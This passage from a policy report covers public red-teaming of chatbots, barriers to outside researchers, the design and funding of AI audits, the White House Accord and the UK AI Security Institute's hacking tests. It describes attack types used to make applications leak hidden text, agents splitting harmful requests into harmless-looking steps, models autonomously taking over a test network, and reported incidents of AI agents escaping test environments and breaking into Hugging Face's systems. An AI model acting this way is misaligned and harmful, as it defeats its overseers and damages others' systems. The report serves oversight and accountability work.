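Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, is the best evidence that others can repeat the method. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 experts from 14 countries, nominated by partner institutes. After a training session, they had three hours to make seven simulated applications leak hidden text, in English and then a regional language, or the reverse. Harder tasks earned slightly more points, and each task was worth fewer points as more people solved it.

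| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Using nuances of language to hide what a request is for | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how a model splits text into small units | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to manners, custom or authority | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

The second row has by far the largest gap, and in the third row the gap is reversed. A developer that tested only in English would therefore misjudge its product, and assuming that every other language was weaker would not correct the error. The same prompt also leaked the text only some of the time.

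Every participant solved at least one task in each part, but only six solved all the tasks. Because the scoring rewarded speed, participants had little reason to look for a second route after finding one. The results show that these applications could leak, but not how many ways they could do so.

### Whose concerns do public exercises serve?

In 2025, Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, studied this question by interviewing 26 practitioners and participants and observing three public events. They distinguish knowledge of how AI works, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge of a culture. Public exercises mainly add cultural knowledge. Some security specialists complained that organisers undervalued knowledge of how AI works, and doubted the findings of people with no training in testing.

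Participants had mixed motives and feelings. Community college students at DEF CON valued the chance to learn. One wanted more Black people to take part, because models make more mistakes about groups they have little data about. Another welcomed open evaluation but feared that companies were "just harvesting data" from people who did not realise what they were giving away.

The main criticism of public red-teaming is that the public gets to test finished systems but has little say in what developers build. Asking people for prompts that produce bad answers also reduces their concerns to labelled examples, much as social media companies do when they ask users to flag posts. Traditional red teams in the armed forces and computer security also examine staff and procedures. People who only type messages to a chatbot cannot find failures in those areas, such as safety alerts that nobody at the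 company reads.

Kennedy and colleagues hope that involving a public body will help civil society set the agenda. The NIST exercise gave civil society little say, since the organisers chose all three tasks. Singapore came closer by letting people from each country decide which stereotypes mattered, but those people were specialists. Japan's six representatives in 2024 came from two universities, a national research centre, the government's AI safety institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024). An organiser could ask the wider public which harms to look for, then recruit testers with the skills to find them.

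### What stops independent researchers?

Researchers who find flaws outside organised events face the barriers described in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024). The paper examines OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and draws on interviews with researchers.

| Barrier | Proposed remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
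| Developers may suspend accounts used for testing | Clear appeals, with a fast track for researchers | The developer still decides the appeal |
| Researchers fear being sued | A safe harbour, which protects people who test in good faith and follow set rules | A company's promise binds only that company |
| Large numbers of queries are expensive | Subsidised access | The developer can favour research it likes |
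| Models change without clear notice | Clear version numbers and stable versions | Keeping old versions available costs money |
| Researchers cannot examine filters or earlier versions of a model | A structured programme with deeper access | Someone has to vet the researchers and protect trade secrets |

Confidentiality agreements are another barrier. Red-teamers hired by developers usually sign them. Singh and colleagues found that some had not told the developer about a safety problem, because reporting it might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later.

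In August 2024, some of the six developers offered subsidised access, but few had adequate appeals processes. Harrington and Vermeulen thought existing safe harbours might be too weak to remove fear of legal action. Companies can change these terms at any time, so a 2024 survey cannot show which of them offer credits or legal protection in December 2026. A public body could help by keeping an up-to-date comparison of every major developer's terms.

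The most ambitious remedy is an independent body that decides which researchers get access. The EU has a partial precedent in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Two groups have used it to ask Microsoft for data about its Copilot assistant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, but sets no minimum terms for outside researchers.

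### What would a public service contain?

A health regulator that wants to test a chatbot that advises patients in English and Tamil first has to define failure, which depends on the chatbot's use. Digital Watch's panel discussed a charity for people with HIV that wanted its chatbot to talk to adolescents about sexual health, a subject most models avoid, so in that case a refusal would be a failure.

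The service would then recruit doctors, Tamil-speaking nurses and security testers from its roster, and would need to pay them for their time. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an open contest with Britain's AI Security Institute and awarded $171,800 to 161 of several thousand entrants, an average of about $1,070 per winner. Prizes attract hobbyists and persistent experts, but a nurse cannot take a week off work for a small chance of winning one.

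A roster of 200 people, each working ten days a year at $800 a day, would cost $1.6 million and supply 2,000 days of work. If a thorough exercise took 30 people ten days, the service could run only six exercises a year, so it would need a published rule for choosing among requests. It could reserve most of the days for public bodies and small companies, and charge the largest developers the full cost.

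Testers would work in a shared environment with a copy of the chatbot, invented patient records and automatic logs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on attacks on Microsoft's products, gives as its first lesson to understand what a system can do and where people use it. So if the real chatbot can book appointments, the copy should be able to book them in a dummy calendar. This part of the service is easy to share. Humane Intelligence announced in February 2026 that it would release its red-teaming software under an open licence later in the year, and in September NIST published a manual for planning evaluations like its 2024 pilot.

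Computing credits would fund automated attacks and repeat tests after a fix. A panel independent of the developers should award the credits, so that researchers with questions the developers don't welcome could apply.

The service could start by protecting testers with contracts in which developers agree not to sue them or close their accounts. Only a law could protect people who test a product without its developer's consent. Such a law should cover testers who stay within an agreed scope, avoid real people's data and report serious flaws privately first, through the kind of channel a flaw-reporting system would provide.

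The service would also need to fix its publication rules before testing starts:

| Material | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Tasks, scoring rules, testers' backgrounds and hours worked | At the end of the exercise |
| Results for each product, task and language | After a fixed period for the developer to reply |
| The developer's reply and the results of a repeat test | On a date set in advance |
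| Working attacks | After a fix, or never if they could cause serious harm |
| Testers' personal details | Only with their consent |

Such rules would replace open-ended confidentiality agreements. They would also make it harder for officials to withhold an embarrassing report, because everyone would know when it was due.

### Do public exercises mainly make developers look good?

Critics have good reason to doubt that these exercises are a public service. Companies chose to submit their products to the Arlington exercise, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to sponsor Gray Swan's contest. In return for modest sums or a few days of access, a developer gets testing, useful data and a reputation for openness. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming could become "security theater", and that companies rarely told outside testers what had changed as a result of their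 work.

A red-teaming exercise that finds no problems is weak evidence that a system is safe, so a company that advertises having "passed" a public exercise is claiming more than the exercise could establish.

The public can benefit from red-teaming even when the developer does too. The DEF CON organisers published a dataset of conversations that had produced harmful content, which later became the basis for a programme that rewarded people for finding flaws. The Singapore exercises produced unflattering findings and a method that other countries can use. Participants also learned how easily a chatbot can mislead them. These benefits came from publishing the results and involving the public, and neither depends on the developer's motives.

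The objection still holds for exercises with no follow-up. A public service could forbid developers to use its name as an endorsement and require a second test as a condition of taking part. Suppose 90 of 300 attacks succeed in the first test and 60 of 300 succeed six months later. The success rate has fallen from 30% to 20%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of that 10-point drop is about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second team would have to be equally skilled and write its own attacks. The public cannot make even a rough comparison of this kind for the products tested in Arlington while the report on the 139 failures remains unpublished.

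## Who should audit AI developers, and who should pay?

An auditor can find out whether anyone at an AI company reads its safety alerts, which red-teamers cannot learn by sending prompts to its chatbot. To do so, the auditor needs internal records, interviews with staff and enough experience to interpret both. Auditors can share some resources, such as standards, but somebody has to pay for each audit, and whoever pays may influence the result.

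### Why the audit itself stays a service

In a hypothetical case, a company's rules forbid it to release a model that could seriously help a novice make a virus, and its staff treat a score above 60% on an internal test as the warning sign. A new model scores 57%, and managers release it. The auditor reads the logs and sees that the testers allowed three attempts per problem, when ten would probably have pushed the score over 60%. One competent auditor might conclude that the company broke its own rule, while another might accept that staff followed the written procedure. The public could not settle the matter by reading the logs, because they contain dangerous answers and trade secrets that the company cannot safely publish.

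Readers of an audit rely on a judgement that they cannot fully check. Each judgement takes expert time and applies to one company for a limited period, so auditors cannot reuse it for another company as they could reuse test software.

To make their judgements consistent, auditors can share a standard for how many attempts a fair test requires, a register of auditors accredited as competent, and a system for assigning auditors to developers. Each would cost little more to run for ten auditors than for five. India's UPI payment system divides work similarly between its operator and the competing banks and apps. But customers soon notice when a payment fails, whereas a careless audit may look the same as a careful one. A shared audit system would therefore also have to check the auditors' work, for example by giving a second auditor the same evidence and comparing the conclusions.

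### What would auditors examine?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by more than 40 contributors, is the fullest plan for auditing AI developers. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

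The contributors want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways in which this can happen:

- The auditor examines the main public product, while an internal research model with wider permissions poses a greater risk.
- The company relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, and the same model becomes more dangerous.
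- Each component passes its own test, but the combination fails. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat and still carry it out as part of an agent that splits the request into harmless-looking steps.
- The public product has strong security, but the company guards the model's parameters badly. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

Auditors would look at a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. If the company cannot account for a month of computing time, it may have trained a model that it didn't mention.

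Audits also go out of date, so the plan matches the timing of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor settings that can change daily. If a company changed something that a conclusion depended on, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change.

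### How sure can an auditor be?

The plan defines four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, auditors mostly have "black-box" access, meaning they send a model questions and read its answers, although they can also switch off some safeguards. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access adds all of them.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
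|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access; sample logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
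| 4. Very high | Continuous | As above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for any developer whose systems are within about a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some other professions would not consider level 1 an audit, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

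Extra money lets an auditor examine more decisions, which lowers the chance of missing violations. Suppose a company made 200 decisions last year about releasing or changing models and broke its own rules in four of them. An auditor who examines 20 random decisions has a 65% chance of missing all four. Examining 100 would reduce that chance to 6%. But a larger sample doesn't help if managers leave the four decisions off the list, so the upper levels require auditors to establish that they have seen everything.

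In January, the contributors considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The contributors want that investment. Sealed computing environments could protect a model's parameters during the technical checks, but auditors would still have to read memos and question people.

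### How much would the public learn?

Even when an outsider sees confidential material, the public may learn little about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Such outside assessments usually take place under confidential contracts, and developers can influence their timing, scope and publication.

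Developers' published safety documents often omit details of their methods, and some do not name the outside evaluators. Readers therefore cannot easily tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding, or whether a second evaluator would have drawn the same conclusion from the unpublished material.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. Secrecy can also hide embarrassing findings, and outsiders cannot tell why something was redacted. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The public would receive a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove. A public scheme could go further by having a second accredited auditor read the redacted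 evidence and report whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion.

### When should a public body do the work?

A government auditor would not depend on a developer for fees. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine American auditing systems divide work between government and private firms. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

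An audit can be split into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to check, risks were uncertain and failures could hurt outsiders. They were also more involved in markets dominated by a few companies. In aviation, government bodies take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

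Advanced AI scores high on all these conditions, though not for every type of check. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit management and security and run black-box tests. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, the public body might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. Government money and industry fees would pay for both the public body and the outside auditors.

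Stein and colleagues recorded who audits in the nine cases but did not measure whether the audits worked. They assume that an auditing system works better when the type of auditor suits the risks, but an industry could have a public auditor for other reasons, such as a past scandal. A public auditor that lacks staff may also end up relying on the company it is supposed to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case in which officials left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

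*Frontier AI Auditing* favors a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". It questions whether most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, adapt to new types of model or match the industry's pace. It also aims to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution, since governments already write the rules and use AI for national security. Some of its contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to win auditing work under a private system. The hiring argument is still serious, because developers compete for the same specialists and can pay them more.

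The two proposals differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both combine public rules with private help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that level 4 would probably need government involvement, partly for access to national security information. The main difference is over who should run tests that need deep access to a model but no state secrets. The choice between government and private auditors for those tests depends on whether a particular government can recruit the staff.

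*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a September policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. An auditor inside the executive branch, such as the US government's AI testing centre, may also face political pressure.

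### Four ways to choose and pay an auditor

| Model | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | The government, whose own staff do the work | Taxpayers, industry fees or both | Recruitment and political pressure |
| Private auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The auditor may lose the client after a bad report |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Contributing developers, perhaps with donors | Developers may leave the fund or influence it |
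| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Developers that opt in | Developers may stay out |

The weakness of the second model is easy to put into numbers. In this illustration, an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If the auditor writes a bad report, there is an even chance that the developer will hire someone else. The expected loss is:

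$1 million × 5 years × 0.5 = $2.5 million

The prospect of losing a client's fees can influence an auditor even if no one offers a bribe or makes a threat. The loss would be smaller if the auditor could find another client or save money by doing less work, but honesty would still cost it money. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. According to Tech Policy Press, the firm ignored signs of fraud.

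If an independent body chooses next year's auditor without considering whether this year's report was favourable, the current auditor has the same expected income whether it reports favourably or unfavourably.

Limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client reduces the danger less directly. In some professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's revenue counts as a threat to independence. Under a 10% limit, the auditor in the illustration would need at least $10 million of revenue, so losing the client would not ruin it, but it would still expect to lose $2.5 million by being honest. The limit would also be hard to meet in such a small industry, since an auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its revenue from each.

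The threat of punishment can deter an auditor from softening a report if the chance of being caught is high enough. An auditor with $10 million of annual revenue would lose $50 million over five years if an oversight body withdrew its accreditation. Softening a report to protect $2.5 million would then lose the auditor money on average if the chance of discovery were above 5%. The oversight body could raise the chance to 5% by repeating one audit in ten, if the repeat audits caught half of the softened reports. But if only three firms could do the work, the body might hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of them.

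### A pooled fund

A plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would have each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, the largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. The proposal compares this with the audit fees of a large American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

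Six companies each paying $10 million a year would provide $60 million. That could pay for 60 level 2 audits at $1 million each, or employ 200 public auditors at a full cost of $300,000 each. For the largest developers, money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the shortage of qualified people.

The formula also helps small companies. A developer that spent $20 million would owe only $10,000, while even a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 or more. Total spending on computing would be a fairer measure than capital spending, though, because a developer that rents its computing power might have lower capital spending and so pay much less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models are equally dangerous.

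Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, would start the fund and provide the first money. That would be quicker than waiting for a law, but it would let the companies shape the rules for choosing their own assessors.

### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists would give this job to a federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign one of the accredited auditors to each audit. Private firms would do the auditing, so the government would not have to hire hundreds of testers. The government would oversee these firms directly, whereas the pooled fund would rely on a nonprofit.

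Voluntary fees weaken the scheme. The companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and a member could leave after a bad report. Neutral assignment would still help, because it would spread the loss across auditors. If ten auditors shared the developer's work equally, and a bad report brought an even chance that the developer would leave the scheme, each auditor would expect to lose $250,000 instead of $2.5 million. But if the developer left, the clearinghouse would lose the whole fee, so its managers would also have a reason to keep developers happy.

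A law could make the fee compulsory for the largest developers. Governments could also refuse to buy AI systems for sensitive uses from companies that have not passed an audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. This would put pressure only on developers that sell to governments. An American clearinghouse also would not reach Chinese developers unless they wanted access to a market that required its audits.

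As a federal body, the clearinghouse is also exposed to the political influence the memo describes. Congress could limit this by publishing the assignment rules and drawing auditors by lot from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. An official would then have to break a published rule to choose a friendly auditor.

### Who may call themselves an auditor?

Neutral assignment depends on having a list of good auditors. The accreditation scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* starts with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. A firm's accreditation would depend on its qualified staff and its quality controls. Few firms have all the necessary skills, so a lead auditor could hire experts from several organisations and take responsibility for the whole report. Academics without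 accreditation could do technical work, which would quickly enlarge the pool of experts.

Under the plan's independence rules, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would wait a set period before working on business between the two. These rules are hard to apply because many of the best-qualified people have worked for a leading developer and still hold its shares, which they may be unable to sell if the company is private. The plan therefore allows them narrow technical roles if they disclose what they own.

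Someone also has to check the auditors. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the US Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals to oversee the auditors of listed American companies. A similar body for AI could inspect audits, withdraw accreditation and pay higher salaries than a government agency can. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that this body's board include people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments be able to appoint and remove board members.

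Accreditation keeps out newcomers with better methods and tends to reward familiar procedures. This is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting because an AI test can become useless within a year. The accrediting body could reduce the problem by setting the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose their methods.

### The White House Accord

The main American scheme uses the second model. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

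1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that laws might follow.

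The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates that the White House published after meeting the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
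| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need standards for them to check. A company could in theory write its standards with the audit in mind.

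As worded, the third layer would have an auditor check a company's controls only against the company's own intentions. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company intended to test its models for hacking once a year, and did so, its controls would pass, even if a sensible expert would want a test before every release.

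The Accord also does not say who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026), the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm, points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate.

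Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from such rules. That is a better reason to be cautious about Desai's remedy than to doubt the gaps Desai identifies, which anyone can check against the two-page text. Established firms can afford accreditation more easily than small research groups, and they may favour the kinds of check they already sell. Desai does want requirements that smaller developers can afford. The article also describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC, which combines a standard review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The private market can clearly produce new services quickly, but the existence of this one is not yet evidence that its audits are rigorous.

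Because each company hires its own auditor under the Accord, the $2.5 million problem remains. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards. They could use those meetings to define independence, agree on a minimum assurance level and let someone else choose the auditors.

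### Could audits protect companies more than people?

An independent auditor can still look at the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, and protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

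*Frontier AI Auditing* says that an audit could give a developer evidence to use in court and help its customers show that they took reasonable care. That is fair if the audit was thorough, but after a shallow one, a person harmed by a chatbot might face a company with a certificate that its controls worked. The paper recognizes this danger and opposes giving companies broad legal protection in return for weak audits. A court or regulator could reduce the danger by giving an audit no weight on risks outside its stated scope.

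Outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in new expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But better rules on independence would not solve the measurement problem. Tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

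Those disagreements affect what auditors check. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most existing rules require developers to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. It also found that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and that company policies only partly cover them. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking. An honest auditor who checked only those areas and compliance with those two laws could give a clean report to a company whose chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves.

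## How close are government AI safety institutes to public infrastructure?

Most government testers depend on developers for access to models, though none depend on them for fees. The AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan and India have no legal right to examine a model, while the EU's AI Office does. These bodies also differ in how much of their work other people can use.

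### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute began with a 2023 policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, rather than with a law. Because it is part of a government department, ministers can change its purpose without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw.

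The AI Security Institute does have specialists and money. Its more than 100 technical staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On October 24, 2026, the government promised it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. It would be £40 million a year over three years or £24 million a year over five. The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the institute tests.

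Four developers (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have agreed to share their most advanced models with the institute before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. GPT-5 is a good example of what early access can achieve. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. CEPA's article concludes that London is the best place for independent reviews of AI, though its author held a Google policy fellowship, so that conclusion calls for some caution.

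The agreements are voluntary, and a developer can decide for each model whether to give the institute access. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that saw Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to approved partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the *Financial Times*' finding that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. A week earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a government spokesperson told ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The public therefore got an outside view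 of OpenAI's newest model but not of the newest model from Anthropic, its main rival.

In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. When another member of Parliament pressed for enforceable standards, a minister replied that existing rules apply to AI systems at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. Those rules may protect a patient once a hospital has installed a product, but they give the institute no right to examine the underlying model beforehand.

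Parliament has had trouble getting access too. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date when members would be away. The delay was minor, but because the institute has no statute, it has no reporting duties of its own that a committee could enforce.

### The institute's hardest hacking test

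On December 1, 2026, the institute published its most striking result so far, using a cyber range it had built, a simulated computer network that a model must break into without human help. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company and contained a weakness that the designers had planted. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

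The new range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The designers followed standard defensive practices and did not deliberately include a way in. They wanted to test whether a model could find and exploit an unplanned route, according to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

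They tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is far too large to be due to chance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

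The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

The test had several limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show how the public versions would behave. The network had automatic defences but no security staff who might notice an attack and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search.

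A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in, so the results are strong evidence that these models can take over a well-defended network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

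The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute had expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute can still use the range to compare the two Astra models by time and cost, but their success rates are identical, so the range is already losing value in the way *No Last Mile* describes. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model usage, and nearly all the expense is in building the next range.

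### What does a government test add to a company's own?

OpenAI had already reached the same conclusion on November 17, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The institute's result supports the rating, mainly on the second criterion.

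The institute's confirmation is still useful because a developer has reasons to rate its own model too low or too high. A low rating avoids costly restrictions, and a high one may impress security customers and investors. The institute sells no models, so it lacks these incentives. It could also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge of real attacks, which most private testers cannot do.

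A government can also test competing companies' models on the same task. On The Last Ones, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to rank them, since two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. But the two scores are comparable, and they would not be if each company had used its own private test. No such comparison exists yet for Zero Energy, though *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute expects to test other developers' models in future.

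Comparisons across the whole market are even harder for a company to supply. The institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models at hacking. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap also applied to the skills that Zero Energy tests, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, and their users could then remove any safeguards. This forecast assumes that results from one set of tests apply to another, but a hospital's security staff would find it more useful than another score for a model with its safeguards off.

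A private test found limits that the institute's result does not show. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, used challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the "hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. Both testers found a sharp improvement, but a reader who knew only the British result might think that GPT-6 Astra could break into anything. Private testers make setup mistakes as well. ITPro reported that errors at Irregular led to the incidents in which AI agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments.

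The public still has to trust OpenAI's claims about the product it can buy. The company says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky security work, but the Zero Energy results cannot show how well those safeguards work. Few outsiders could repeat the test, because OpenAI offers the less restricted version only to approved security users. The institute tested the model from November 10 to 13, but its report was less useful to buyers because it appeared two weeks after OpenAI's own safety document.

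### The letter of November 29

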